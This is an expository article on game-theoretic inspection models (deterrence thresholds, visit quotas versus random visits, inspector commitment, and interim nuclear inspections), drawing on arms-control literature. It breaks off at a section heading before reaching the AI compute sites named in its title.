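# Inspection games: deterring treaty violations with randomized on-site visits, and what the models imply for AI compute sites

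## The inspector's problem and the condition for deterrence

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two players with opposed interests. The inspector checks whether a rule is being followed, usually with too few visits to check everything. The inspected party, which may be a state, a company or the operator of a single plant, can gain by breaking the rule and will hide the breach if it does. Inspectors can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, to work out how often and how unpredictably to visit, and how heavy the penalty must be for the inspected party to be better off complying. Inspection games were first applied to arms control. Tax authorities, ticket inspectors and environmental agencies face the same problem, as would anyone checking data centers under an AI agreement.

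The first of these models date from the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, distinguish three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, theorists worked mainly on a nuclear test ban and gave little thought to measurement error. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 then shifted the field towards accounting for nuclear material, and theorists added statistics to their models. In the third phase, after about 1985, governments agreed treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and the NPT system had what many saw as failures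 in Iraq and North Korea. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph that grew out of German support for nuclear safeguards, concede that verification systems other than that of the NPT have made little use of such models, and that even under the NPT governments set the frequency of visits by agreement and budget for it.

Visits are scarce because they require inspectors, travel and the host's patience. The largest example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. By its own count, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or about eleven days per site.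 The average site therefore has no inspector present for most of the year, though the agency may have left cameras and seals there.

Inspection games resemble two other problems, quality control and search, but differ from both. In quality control, the inspector also has few checks and many places to look, but nobody is trying to evade inspection. If the planner knows how likely a machine is to break down at each age, the best schedule balances the cost of inspections against the cost of finding a breakdown late, and publishing that schedule does no harm. In a search problem, there is an opponent, such as a submarine that a destroyer is hunting. Avenhaus and Krieger set this apart as well, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding. An inspector, unlike the destroyer, wants the other side to decide not to break the rules.

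### When compliance pays

Suppose that a violation brings the inspected party a gain *d* if the inspector misses it and a loss *b* if the inspector finds it, and that compliance brings 0. Let *P* be the detection probability, the chance that the inspector finds a violation if there is one. A violation is then worth, on average,

(1 − *P*)*d* − *Pb*.

Compliance pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which happens when

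*P* ≥ *d*/(*b* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. Dividing top and bottom by *d* gives 1/(1 + *b*/*d*), so only the penalty ratio *b*/*d* matters, not the absolute size of the gain or loss. The same idea of deterrence appears throughout the literature. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on violations that an inspector must find before a deadline, inspections deter if the inspected party expects a lower payoff from illegal behavior than from legal behavior.

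If the penalty is four times the gain (*b*/*d* = 4), the threshold is 0.2, so the inspector can miss nearly four violations in five and still deter violation. If the penalty is only a ninth of the gain (*b*/*d* = 1/9), the threshold rises to 0.9. If detection has no consequences (*b* = 0), even certain detection only makes the inspected party indifferent between violating and complying. The inspected party is also indifferent whenever the detection probability is exactly at the threshold, and nobody knows *b* and *d* precisely, so a sensible inspector aims somewhat above it.

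Detection takes two steps, a visit and a finding. Let *p* be the probability that a visit takes place while the violation can still be found, and let the non-detection probability *β* be the chance that such a visit misses it nevertheless. Then *P* = *p*(1 − *β*), and the visit probability that deterrence requires is

*p* ≥ *d*/[(1 − *β*)(*b* + *d*)].

| Penalty ratio *b*/*d* | Detection probability needed | Visit probability needed, *β* = 0.2 | Visit probability needed, *β* = 0.5 |
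|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| 1/9 | 0.90 | out of reach | out of reach |

In the last row the formula gives values above 1. A single visit finds a violation with probability 1 − *β*, so once *β* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *d*), even a certain visit does not deter. With a penalty ratio of 1/9, that limit is 0.1. The inspector then has to find better instruments, visit more than once while the violation is still visible, or persuade someone to raise the penalty.

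High values of *β* are realistic. Avenhaus and Krieger describe European stores for spent reactor fuel that hold 80 to 190 sealed casks. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves perhaps two to three hours for seals after overhead, so an inspector can check about 30. If a diverter has broken one seal out of 100, a random sample of 30 finds it with probability 0.3. *β* is then 0.7, and with a penalty ratio of 4 the necessary visit probability rises from 0.2 to two thirds.

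These probabilities apply to the period during which a visit could find the violation, not to a calendar year. If evidence of the violation lasts a month, a visit probability of 0.2 means visiting in one month out of five, or two to three times a year. If the evidence lasts a week, the same probability requires more than ten visits a year.

For many violations, the gain also grows the longer they go on, so Avenhaus and Krieger let *d* stand for the gain per unit of time. They assume that a thorough check at the end of the year finds any violation that earlier visits have missed. A violator therefore always incurs the penalty *b*, but its gain depends on how long detection takes. Complying is the better choice if the expected time to detection is shorter than *b*/*d*. For example, when the penalty equals the gain from six months of undetected violation, the visits deter if they bring the expected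 time to detection below six months.

The weak point of this analysis is the penalty ratio. Avenhaus and Krieger call quantities such as *b* and *d* political parameters, and they admit that in many applications these can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. An agency may prefer to fix a detection probability and ignore motives, but it cannot avoid the question, because every detection probability is sufficient for some penalty ratios and insufficient for others. A target of 0.9 is enough for any state whose penalty ratio is at least 1/9, while a target of 0.2 is enough only for those at 4 or above. For one state, choosing the target is equivalent to guessing the ratio. This equivalence fails when several states have different incentives, which caused controversy inside the IAEA, where administrators still wanted a common technical standard. The American statistician Carl Bennett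 remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". An agency could set the rate for the most tempted state and apply it to everyone, but it would then make most of its visits in places where fewer would have been enough.

### Why neither side can be predictable

So far the inspector has only had to choose *p*. Once visits cost something, the inspector also has a reason to avoid them, and the problem becomes a game. The model here covers a single period and sets the inspector's loss from an undetected violation at 1. A visit costs *c*, and a detected violation causes the inspector a loss of *a*, a number between 0 and 1. A detected violation is less bad than an undetected one but still worse than compliance because, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains, it means that the inspection regime has failed. The model initially assumes that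 visits find every violation. In the table, the inspector's payoff comes first and the inspected party's second.

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −*c*, 0 | −*c* − *a*, −*b* |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −1, *d* |

If the inspector is sure to visit, the inspected party complies, since it prefers 0 to −*b*. But if the inspected party is sure to comply, a visit wastes *c*, so the inspector prefers to stay away. If the inspector is sure to stay away, the inspected party violates and collects *d*. If the inspected party is sure to violate, the inspector prefers to visit, provided that *c* is smaller than 1 − *a*. Under that condition, one side would gain by switching in each of the four cells, so none of them is an equilibrium.

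The same thing happens with dates. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, consider an inspector with one visit in a fixed period and an operator who chooses when to start polluting. If the operator were sure to start at a given moment, the inspector would come immediately afterwards, so the operator would do better to wait until just after the visit. The inspector would then do better to come later still, and so on. A fixed inspection date fails because the operator can start polluting just after it.

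What remains is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomize and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities. It has a slightly odd logic: each player's probability has to be the one that leaves the *other* player indifferent, because a player with a clear favorite among its options would not randomize at all. If the inspector visits with probability *p*, a violation is worth −*pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* to the inspected party. Setting this equal to 0, the value of compliance, gives

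*p*\* = *d*/(*b* + *d*),

which is the deterrence threshold again. If the inspected party violates with probability *q*, a visit is worth −*c* − *qa* to the inspector and staying away is worth −*q*. The two are equal when

*q*\* = *c*/(1 − *a*).

These are special cases of the formulas that von Stengel gives for any two-by-two game with circular preferences of this kind. When visits can miss a violation, both denominators gain a factor of 1 − *β*, so *p*\* = *d*/[(1 − *β*)(*b* + *d*)] and *q*\* = *c*/[(1 − *β*)(1 − *a*)]. A higher chance of missing a violation therefore raises the rates of both visits and violations. These formulas hold as long as *p*\* and *q*\* are both below 1.

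Suppose *b*/*d* = 4 and *β* = 0.2, a visit costs a fiftieth of the harm from an undetected violation (*c* = 0.02), and a detected violation does half that harm (*a* = 0.5). The inspector visits with probability 0.25 and the inspected party violates with probability 0.05. If the cost of a visit doubles, the violation probability doubles to 0.1, but the visit probability stays at 0.25 because the inspector's costs do not affect the inspected party's payoffs. Similarly, a heavier penalty lowers the visit probability but leaves the violation probability unchanged, at least when the inspector cannot publicly commit to a visit probability in advance.

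Avenhaus and Krieger deliberately leave the cost of a visit out of the inspector's payoff. They argue that the IAEA works with a budget fixed by its member states, so an inspector there saves nothing by staying at home and instead has a given number of visits to place well. Visits are also limited in the games that von Stengel studies, where using one today leaves the inspector one fewer for later. The circle of preferences remains, but it comes from the limited supply of visits rather than the expense of each one. This is probably the better description of an inspectorate with a yearly allocation, while the version with a cost per visit suits an agency that can hire more inspectors if it chooses.

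### Two ways to be wrong

After a visit, an inspector has to decide from the evidence whether to raise an alarm. Rothenstein and Zamir treat this decision as a statistical test, in which the null hypothesis is that the operator acted legally and the alternative is that it did not. The inspector can make two errors. A false alarm, or error of the first kind, is raising an alarm when there was no violation, and its probability is *α*. A missed detection, or error of the second kind, is finding nothing when there was a violation, and its probability is *β*.

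*α* applies only to sites that comply, and *β* only to sites in violation while a visit could still find the violation. If one site in twenty is in violation, *β* is 0.2 and there are no false alarms, then about 1 percent of the sites that pass a visit are in violation, not 20 percent.

How the two errors relate depends on what the inspector does on site. An inspector who counts items or checks whether seals are intact may miss a broken seal because it wasn't in the sample, but will hardly ever report an intact seal as broken, so *β* is positive and *α* is practically zero. Scales and chemical analyses, however, have errors of their own. A small shortfall of material may therefore mean theft or only measurement error, and the inspector has to choose how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more missed detections. In general, as Avenhaus and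 Krieger note, *β* tends towards 1 as *α* tends towards 0. In arms control a false alarm harms both sides, so the choice of *α* has to take that harm into account, whereas medical researchers can settle on a conventional value.

Ordinary statistics does not suffice, because the inspected party, rather than nature, determines which hypothesis is true. It also chooses how to violate the treaty, for instance by taking a lot of material at once or a little from many places, which affects the data the inspector sees. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, starts from the observation that a test becomes a game when someone who wants to conceal an illegal act can manipulate the data.

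### Three meanings of "announced"

People who argue about announced and unannounced inspections often mean different things by "announced". The word can refer to the date of a visit, its probability, or what the inspected party can observe of past visits.

In everyday use, the inspected party knows the date of an announced inspection beforehand, doesn't know the date of an unannounced one, and gets hours or days of warning before a short-notice one. The IAEA's complementary access, a right to enter places beyond the usual inspection points, is short-notice. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors gain entry within 24 hours and in some cases with as little as two hours' notice. Whether two hours is too much depends on the violation, since it is too short to dismantle an enrichment plant but long enough to shut down a computer or shred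 a file. In the deterrence condition, notice weakens deterrence through *β*, because the visit still takes place but is more likely to find nothing.

An inspector can also publish the probability of a visit and keep the date secret. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" or other randomizing device to decide in each period whether to visit, with odds that the other side can verify. Publishing the odds does not lower the probability of detection. The calculation of *d*/(*b* + *d*) assumes that the inspected party has a fair idea of *P*, because a party that underestimates the risk may violate when complying would serve it better. Keeping the rate of visits secret helps an inspector mainly when the true rate is too low to deter violations.

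Finally, the inspected party may or may not notice a visit when it happens. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast on-site inspections, which the operator sees, with remote or instrumental surveillance, which it may not. Rothenstein and Zamir assume "silent" inspections, which the operator learns about only if they end in an alarm. Most treaty inspections are not silent, since a team of foreigners has to enter the site. A party that sees visits can count them, and if it also knows how many the inspector has for the year, the detection probability changes with every visit. After the last visit, it is zero until the next period begins, even if the dates were chosen at random.

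## A fixed number of visits over many periods: the test-ban model

Dresher modeled the counting problem as a game with *n* periods and *m* visits, where *m* is smaller than *n*. A period could be a month or one of a series of suspicious tremors. He also had in mind agreements limiting military production, under which an inspector examines a fixed number of items from a factory's assembly line.

In the basic version, the inspected party violates at most once, and only a visit in the same period finds the violation. Each period therefore lasts as long as a violation stays detectable. Ferguson and Melolidakis present the game in *On the Inspection Game* as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Their smuggler knows from the start how many visits the inspector has and learns of each visit as it happens.

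### Working backwards from the last month

Let the gain from an undetected violation be 1, so that the loss *b* from a detected one is also the penalty ratio. Complying in every period is worth 0. Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be the inspected party's expected gain when *n* periods and *m* visits remain and both sides play as well as they can. With no visits left, the inspected party can violate safely, so *w*(*n*, 0) = 1. With as many visits as periods, the inspector visits in every period and the inspected party complies, so *w*(*n*, *n*) = 0.

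The smallest interesting case has two months and one visit. The table gives the inspected party's payoffs, depending on what the two sides do in the first month.

| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 1 | −*b* |
| Inspector stays away | 0 | 1 |

The top left cell is 1 because the inspected party has seen the inspector use its only visit and can violate in the second month without risk. The cell below is 0 because an inspector that stays away in the first month will certainly come in the second. As in the single-period game, the inspector chooses the visit probability *p* that leaves the inspected party indifferent between complying and violating. Complying is worth *p* and violating is worth (1 − *p*) − *pb*, so *p* = 1/(2 + *b*). The inspected party's expected gain has the same value. With *b* = 1, both are one third.

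With three months and one visit, only the left-hand column changes. If the inspector comes in the first month, the inspected party again gets 1. If not, two months and one visit remain, which with *b* = 1 are worth the one third just calculated. The condition is now *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 = 1 − 2*p*, so *p* = 1/4 and the gain is 1/2. The same step works for any number of periods and visits:

*p* · *w*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) · *w*(*n* − 1, *m*) = (1 − *p*) − *pb*.

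The left side is the value of complying now and playing on, and the right side is the value of violating now. von Stengel gives the solution in closed form:

*w*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

*p*(*n*, *m*) = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *m*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. For three months, one visit and *b* = 1, *s*(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and C(2, 1) = 2, so the gain is again 1/2.

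### Three visits in twelve months

With twelve monthly periods and three visits, C(11, 3) is 165 and *s*(12, 3) is *b*³ + 12*b*² + 66*b* + 220. If *b* = 1, this sum is 299, so the inspected party's expected gain is 165/299, or 0.55, and the inspector visits in the first month with probability 67/299, or 0.22. If *b* = 10, the sum is 3,080, the expected gain falls to 0.054, and the probability of a first-month visit falls to 0.086.

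A penalty ten times as large cuts the gain to about a tenth, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero when there are fewer visits than periods. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that the inspector has no deterring strategy in this game, although the inspected party complies some of the time.

This is because the inspected party can see when the quota runs out. One of its best replies is to comply while the inspector has visits left and violate once it has none. This strategy earns exactly *w*, so 0.55 and 0.054 are also the probabilities that the third visit takes place before the twelfth month.

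The inspector can make this less likely only by saving visits for later. Three visits in twelve months average 0.25 per month, but with *b* = 10 the inspector visits in the first month with probability 0.086. The formulas imply that, if the inspected party complies, the inspector makes no visits in the first nine months and then visits in each of the last three in 43 percent of years. With *b* = 1 this happens in fewer than 3 percent of years. If the inspector has only one visit for the year, von Stengel shows that it is equally likely to fall in any of the first eleven months and 1 + *b* times as likely to fall in the last month as in any one of the others. At *b* = 10, the probability of a visit in the last month is therefore one half. The inspector should choose its dates uniformly at random only when *b* = 0, meaning that detection ends the scheme but carries no penalty.

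At *b* = 10, the deterrence threshold is a visit probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The inspector starts slightly below it, at 0.086, where violating at once and waiting are both worth 0.054. The inspector can do no better with a quota of three visits. If it instead visited with probability 0.091 every month until its visits were gone, violating in the first month would be worth nothing, but the visits would run out sooner and waiting would be worth 0.071.

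The inspector does worse if visits can miss violations. Avenhaus and Krieger extend the solution to a non-detection probability *β*. As long as *β* is below *b*/(*b* + 1), the formula for the gain still holds if *b* is replaced by *b*(1 − *β*) − *β*, the average loss from a violation that coincides with a visit. With *b* = 10, a *β* of 0.2 raises the gain from 0.054 to 0.085, and a *β* of 0.5 raises it to 0.19. Above the limit, the inspected party is certain to violate at some point in the year. The inspector then has no reason to save visits for later and is equally likely to visit on any date.

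### Visits that nobody can count

Suppose instead that the inspector visits each month with probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier months. A violation is then worth 1 − *p*(1 + *b*) in every month, so the inspected party gains nothing by waiting to see when visits happen. With *b* = 10, a monthly probability of 1/11 brings this value to zero. The inspector then deters violations fully with an average of 12/11, or about 1.1, visits a year, whereas a quota of three does not.

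Even with independent draws, deterrence depends on the penalty. If the penalty ratio *b* is 1, the monthly probability of a visit must be one half, or six visits a year on average. An inspector limited to an average of three visits a year deters violations only if *b* is at least 3.

Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose the inspector picks three of the twelve months at random, and the inspected party either cannot observe visits or has to fix the date of its violation at the start of the year. Each month then has a one-in-four chance of a visit, and a violation is worth 1 − (1 + *b*)/4. This is 0.5 with *b* = 1 and −1.75 with *b* = 10, so the inspected party prefers to comply in the second case. At *b* = 10, two secret visits would also be enough to deter a violation, but one would fall just short. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that an inspected party that can count visits always does better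 than one that cannot.

The next table gives the most the inspected party can expect under each arrangement, where 0 means it does at least as well by complying.

| Arrangement over twelve months | Average visits | Gain, *b* = 1 | Gain, *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of three, visits counted | 3 | 0.55 | 0.054 |
| Three secret dates, no counting | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent draws, *p* = 1/11 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0 |
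| Independent draws, *p* = 1/4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent draws, *p* = 1/2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Independent draws are hard to budget for. At a monthly probability of 1/11, the inspector makes no visits in 32 percent of years and more than three in about 2 percent. If it has money for only three a year and the inspected party knows this, the cap works as a quota and the gain from waiting rises back to 0.071. The inspector therefore needs a reserve, or must pool its budget over many sites so that busy years at some offset quiet years at others.

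Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare two games that differ only in whether the number of visits is fixed or merely expected. They report no deterrence effect when the number is fixed, and warn that an expected number may cost more. In their monograph two years later, they were less enthusiastic about expected numbers. They solve a three-period game with an expected number of visits and find that the inspected party's payoff is the same as with a fixed number, so neither has an advantage.

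The two findings are compatible because the inspected party in the later calculation *must* violate once. Similarly, a player who watches cards being dealt from a shuffled pack and must bet once that the next card will be black cannot improve the odds by waiting, because the chance that the remaining cards become more favorable is offset by the chance that they become less favorable. A player who is free not to bet can wait until most of the remaining cards are black, and decline to bet if that never happens. An inspected party that can comply all year is like this second player, since it can track how much of the inspection quota is left and violate only if the odds become favorable.

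A random number of visits is therefore not enough either, because deterrence requires that past visits carry no information about future ones. Suppose that each year an inspector draws one date with probability 10/11 and two dates with probability 1/11. This also averages 12/11 visits a year, but after a visit in January, the chance of another in any particular month later that year is about 1.5 percent, far below the threshold of 9 percent.

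Avenhaus and Krieger also reject the popular argument against quotas that the inspected party will just wait for the last visit and then violate. They point out that waiting is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games they study. They are right about games in which both sides choose simultaneously, since an inspector who expected the other side to wait would save its last visit for the last month. Their objection no longer holds once the inspector has publicly committed to a schedule of visit probabilities.

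### The penalty paradox

As in the single-period game, the probability of a violation in the first month does not depend on the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger's formulas for two months and one visit give a probability of 1/(2 + *b*) that the inspector visits in the first month and 1/(2 − *a*) that the inspected party violates in that month, where *a* is again the inspector's loss from a detected violation. With *a* = 0.5, the violation probability is two thirds for any *b*. With twelve months, three visits and the same *a*, von Stengel's solution gives a first-month violation probability of 0.088 at both *b* = 1 and *b* = 10.

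The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in games between police and potential offenders, and it is often named after him. Suppose a legislature doubles a fine. If the police kept patrolling as before, nobody would offend, and patrols would be wasted effort. The police therefore patrol less, until offending is again as good as obeying. The heavier fine lowers the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of offending unchanged. Researchers have since tested this prediction in laboratories.

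The paradox does not fully hold in a game with a quota. A heavier penalty leads the inspector to hold its visit back, so the quota runs out early less often. In the two-month example with *a* = 0.5, raising the penalty tenfold, from *b* = 1 to *b* = 10, lowers the probability of a violation in either month only from 0.78 to 0.69.

### The inspector announces its odds

The paradox rests on the assumption that neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped this assumption for the inspector. He argued that an inspector can announce the probabilities with which it will visit, but the other side, having already promised to comply, can hardly announce that it will violate the treaty with probability 0.05.

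In the single-period example with a penalty ratio of 4 and a visit cost of 0.02, the inspector can cut its expected loss from 0.05 to 0.005 by committing to a visit probability. Without commitment, the inspector visits with probability 0.25 and the inspected party violates with probability 0.05. If the inspector binds itself to the same 0.25, the inspected party gains nothing by violating. Once it complies, the inspector loses only the cost of the visits, 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005.

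At an inspection probability of exactly 0.25, the inspected party is indifferent, and Maschler assumed it would do what suits the inspector. According to von Stengel, Maschler noted that an inspector who doubts this can announce a slightly higher probability and lose almost nothing.

If the inspector can commit to a visit probability, a heavier penalty reduces the visits needed to deter violations. Raising the penalty ratio from 4 to 9 lowers the necessary visit probability from 0.25 to 0.125 and halves the cost, while violations stay at zero. An inspector whose budget allows a probability of only 0.125 could deter violations at a ratio of 9 but not at 4.

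In the game with a quota, the inspector commits to the same visit probabilities it would have used without committing. In von Stengel's solution, the inspected party then always complies while visits remain and violates as soon as they run out, so the inspector never catches a violation. The following figures are for twelve months, three visits and *a* = 0.5.

| Penalty ratio | Inspector's expected loss without commitment | Inspector's expected loss with commitment |
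|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.054 |

The heavier penalty helps the inspector only with commitment, in which case it cuts the inspector's expected loss by nine tenths. The inspected party's expected gain is the same in both columns, 0.55 or 0.054 depending on the penalty, because commitment changes its behavior but not what it can earn. The remaining 0.054 comes from the quota, and commitment cannot remove it.

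The announcement is hard to make credible because, if it works, the inspected party complies and the inspector then has a strong incentive to skip the visit. Von Stengel acknowledges that the result therefore depends on the inspector's power to commit. He suggests that a treaty could prescribe an overall frequency of visits, with a public randomization device, instead of a fixed number.

The parties have to be able to check the random draws as well as the visits, because visits alone may show too late that the inspector has stopped trying. At a monthly probability of 1/11, an honest inspector makes no visit in almost a third of years, so one quiet year is weak evidence. Four years without a visit would be strong evidence, since an honest inspector would have only about a 1 percent chance of making none, but a violator may not need four years. The inspector could, for instance, deposit a sealed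 list of draws with a third party before the year begins and open each month's entry when the month is over. This would keep the draws secret while they matter and let anyone later compare them with the visits that took place.

Funding also affects whether the threat of inspection is credible. An inspector is more tempted to skip a visit if the money saved can be spent on something else than if unspent travel funds lapse at the end of the year. The budget also has to cover years that happen to need more visits than usual, or the inspected party will expect the visits to stop when the money runs out.

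A quota is much easier to verify, because both sides can count the visits, and it limits how many visits the host must accept. This may help explain why arms control treaties so often contain quotas despite the weakness shown in Dresher's model.

### Several violations with different rewards

A party that steals nuclear material may need several thefts before it has enough for a bomb, and the last one is worth far more than the others. Von Stengel extends the game to this case. The inspected party plans up to *k* violations, at most one per period, and the *i*-th success brings a reward *r*ᵢ. It keeps what it has gained so far if the inspector catches it later, but the first detection ends the game and costs *b* times the reward that it was trying to collect. The expected gain becomes

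[*r*₁C(*n* − 1, *m*) + *r*₂C(*n* − 2, *m*) + … + *r*ₖC(*n* − *k*, *m*)] / *s*(*n*, *m*).

The weights decline because each further theft requires the earlier ones to have succeeded. With twelve months, three visits and *b* = 10, the weights for three thefts are 165, 120 and 84. The scheme's expected gain is 0.31 if the thefts are worth 1, 1 and 8, in that order, and 0.49 if the most valuable one comes first.

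The visit probabilities depend on the number of periods and visits left and on *b*, but not on how many violations the inspected party has planned or already carried out. This is convenient because an inspector who stayed away last month does not know what happened there. Dresher had solved the game both for a single violation and for a party that violates as often as it can, but he did not calculate the visit probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had, he would most likely have noticed that they were the same in both cases.

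The result holds only if penalties are proportional to rewards. Von Stengel proves that under any other rule, the best visit probability depends on how many violations have already succeeded, which the inspector cannot observe. Proportional penalties are plausible for fines but less so for a state that takes nuclear material, because other governments might react to the first small theft about as strongly as to the last. The ratio of penalty to reward would then be high for the early thefts and low for the last one.

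The results also depend on the rule that detection ends the game. Ferguson and Melolidakis study a polluter who continues after being caught and can dump one truckload of toxic waste in the river each day. Dumping a load costs the polluter 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise, while legal disposal costs *q* per load. If there are as many loads as days, the inspector should watch with the same probability *q* each day until its visits run out. With twenty days, twenty loads, a single visit and *q* = 1/2, the inspector uses its visit on the first day with probability 1/2.

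The inspector gains nothing by keeping its visit in reserve here, because the polluter gains nothing by waiting. The polluter has a fresh load every day, and holding back today's does not give it an extra chance to dump tomorrow, so its choice each morning depends only on that day's risk. In Dresher's game, the violator has only one violation to carry out and can save it for a safer time, which is why an inspector with one visit saves it for the last month with high probability.

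## When to visit a nuclear facility between annual inventories

In Dresher's game, inspectors can detect a violation only in the month it happens. A theft of nuclear material can still be detected later, because the material stays missing. About once a year, inspectors check a facility's whole stock against its records, in what the IAEA calls a physical inventory verification. If someone removed plutonium in February, the next inventory should reveal it, but by then the plutonium could be in a weapon. Inspectors therefore make lighter visits between inventories, called interim inspections, and have to decide when to make them.

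Avenhaus and Krieger model a year with an inventory at each end and *k* interim inspections in between. The facility operator can start one violation, whenever it chooses. Again, *d* is the gain per unit of time, so a violation lasting Δ*t* is worth *d*Δ*t* − *b* to the operator. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the inventory detects every violation, which they admit is an idealization. If *b* exceeds the gain from a full year of violation, the annual inventory alone is enough to deter the operator.

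The first step of the analysis is to assume that the operator will violate and find the plan of visits that minimizes the expected time to detection, given that the operator tries to maximize it. This requires only technical quantities, such as the number of visits and the non-detection probability *β*. The second step is to compare the resulting time with *b*/*d* to see whether the operator would rather comply. States that have signed a treaty may find the first assumption insulting. Avenhaus and Krieger quote Grümm's 1983 reply that airport staff also treat every bag as if it might contain prohibited goods, without suspecting any particular passenger.

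### One visit and three possible dates

Suppose the inspector can make one visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The operator can start a violation at the beginning of the year or just after any of these dates. The table gives the time to detection in quarters.

| Violation starts | Visit after 1 quarter | Visit after 2 quarters | Visit after 3 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
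| After 1 quarter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After 2 quarters | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After 3 quarters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 3 in the second row, for example, means that an operator who starts just after the inspector has left has three quarters until the inventory. Starting after three quarters is a poor choice, since the inventory always ends the violation one quarter later.

If the inspector always came in the middle of the year, the operator could violate undetected for two quarters by starting either at the beginning of the year or just after the visit. Choosing among the three dates with equal probability is no better, because an operator who starts at the beginning of the year still has two quarters on average before detection. The best plan is to come on the first date with probability 1/3, on the second with probability 1/2 and on the third with probability 1/6. The expected time to detection is then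 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whether the operator starts at the beginning of the year, just after the first date or just after the second.

These probabilities make the operator indifferent between starting and waiting. If it waits until the end of the first quarter instead of starting at the beginning of the year, it gains two quarters if the visit falls on the first date and loses one otherwise. These balance when 2*q*₁ = 1 − *q*₁, so *q*₁ = 1/3. Waiting another quarter gains one quarter if the visit falls on the second date and loses one otherwise, so *q*₂ = 1/2. The third date gets the remaining 1/6. The second date is the most likely because a visit on the first leaves a long gap before the inventory, and a visit on the third adds little when the inventory is only a quarter away.

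The operator complies if (11/6)*d* is less than *b*, meaning that the penalty outweighs the gain from 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, of violation. Without the visit, the penalty would have to outweigh the gain from twelve months. The visit therefore changes the behavior only of operators whose penalty lies between these two values.

A small change in the assumptions can change the plan a lot. If a visit also caught a violation that started on the same date, the best probabilities would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the expected time to detection would fall to four months. Which assumption is right depends on whether the operator can wait to start a violation until it is too late for the inspector to come that day.

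### Visits that miss

When visits can miss a violation, *b*/*d* has to be higher. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the threshold is 11/6 + *β* quarters for *β* below 1/6, 5/3 + 2*β* from there up to *β* = 2/3, and 1 + 3*β* above that. It reaches 4 quarters, the whole year, at *β* = 1, when visits never detect anything. The plans in the next table follow from the same indifference conditions as before.

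| *β* | Visit probabilities on the three dates | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 5.5 months |
| 1/6 | 2/5, 3/5, 0 | 6 months |
| 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 8 months |
| 2/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 9 months |
| 1 | irrelevant | 12 months |

The less reliable the visit, the earlier it should take place. An operator who expects the visit to miss a violation has little reason to wait until the visit is over, so the operator starts the violation sooner and the inspector has to come sooner. Once *β* is above 2/3, neither side randomizes. The operator starts at the beginning of the year, and the inspector comes on the first date.

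The European stores for spent fuel fall in this range, since *β* is about 0.7 for a one-day visit there. With a single one-day visit, the expected time to detection is 9.3 months. With one-day visits on all three dates, it is 1 + *β* + *β*² + *β*³ quarters, or 7.6 months. That is still longer than the 5.5 months expected with one visit that never misses a violation.

Avenhaus and Krieger calculate what it would take to bring the expected time down to six months for a store with 100 casks.

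| Interim inspections per year | Largest *β* allowed | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked per year | Time for seals per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 84 | 84 | 7 h |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 4 h 10 min |
| 3 | 0.54 | 46 | 138 | 3 h 50 min |

One thorough visit needs the fewest seals and the least travel. But none of the three options fits into the two to three hours that a one-day visit leaves for seals, so the inspector would have to stay overnight or bring a colleague, and those costs could favor more visits. Avenhaus and Krieger's *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (2010), a study for the European Commission, suggests that an inspectorate can use such results either to calculate the detection time for a given number of visits and *β*, or to find the cheapest combination of the two that achieves a chosen detection time.

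### An operator who waits for the visit

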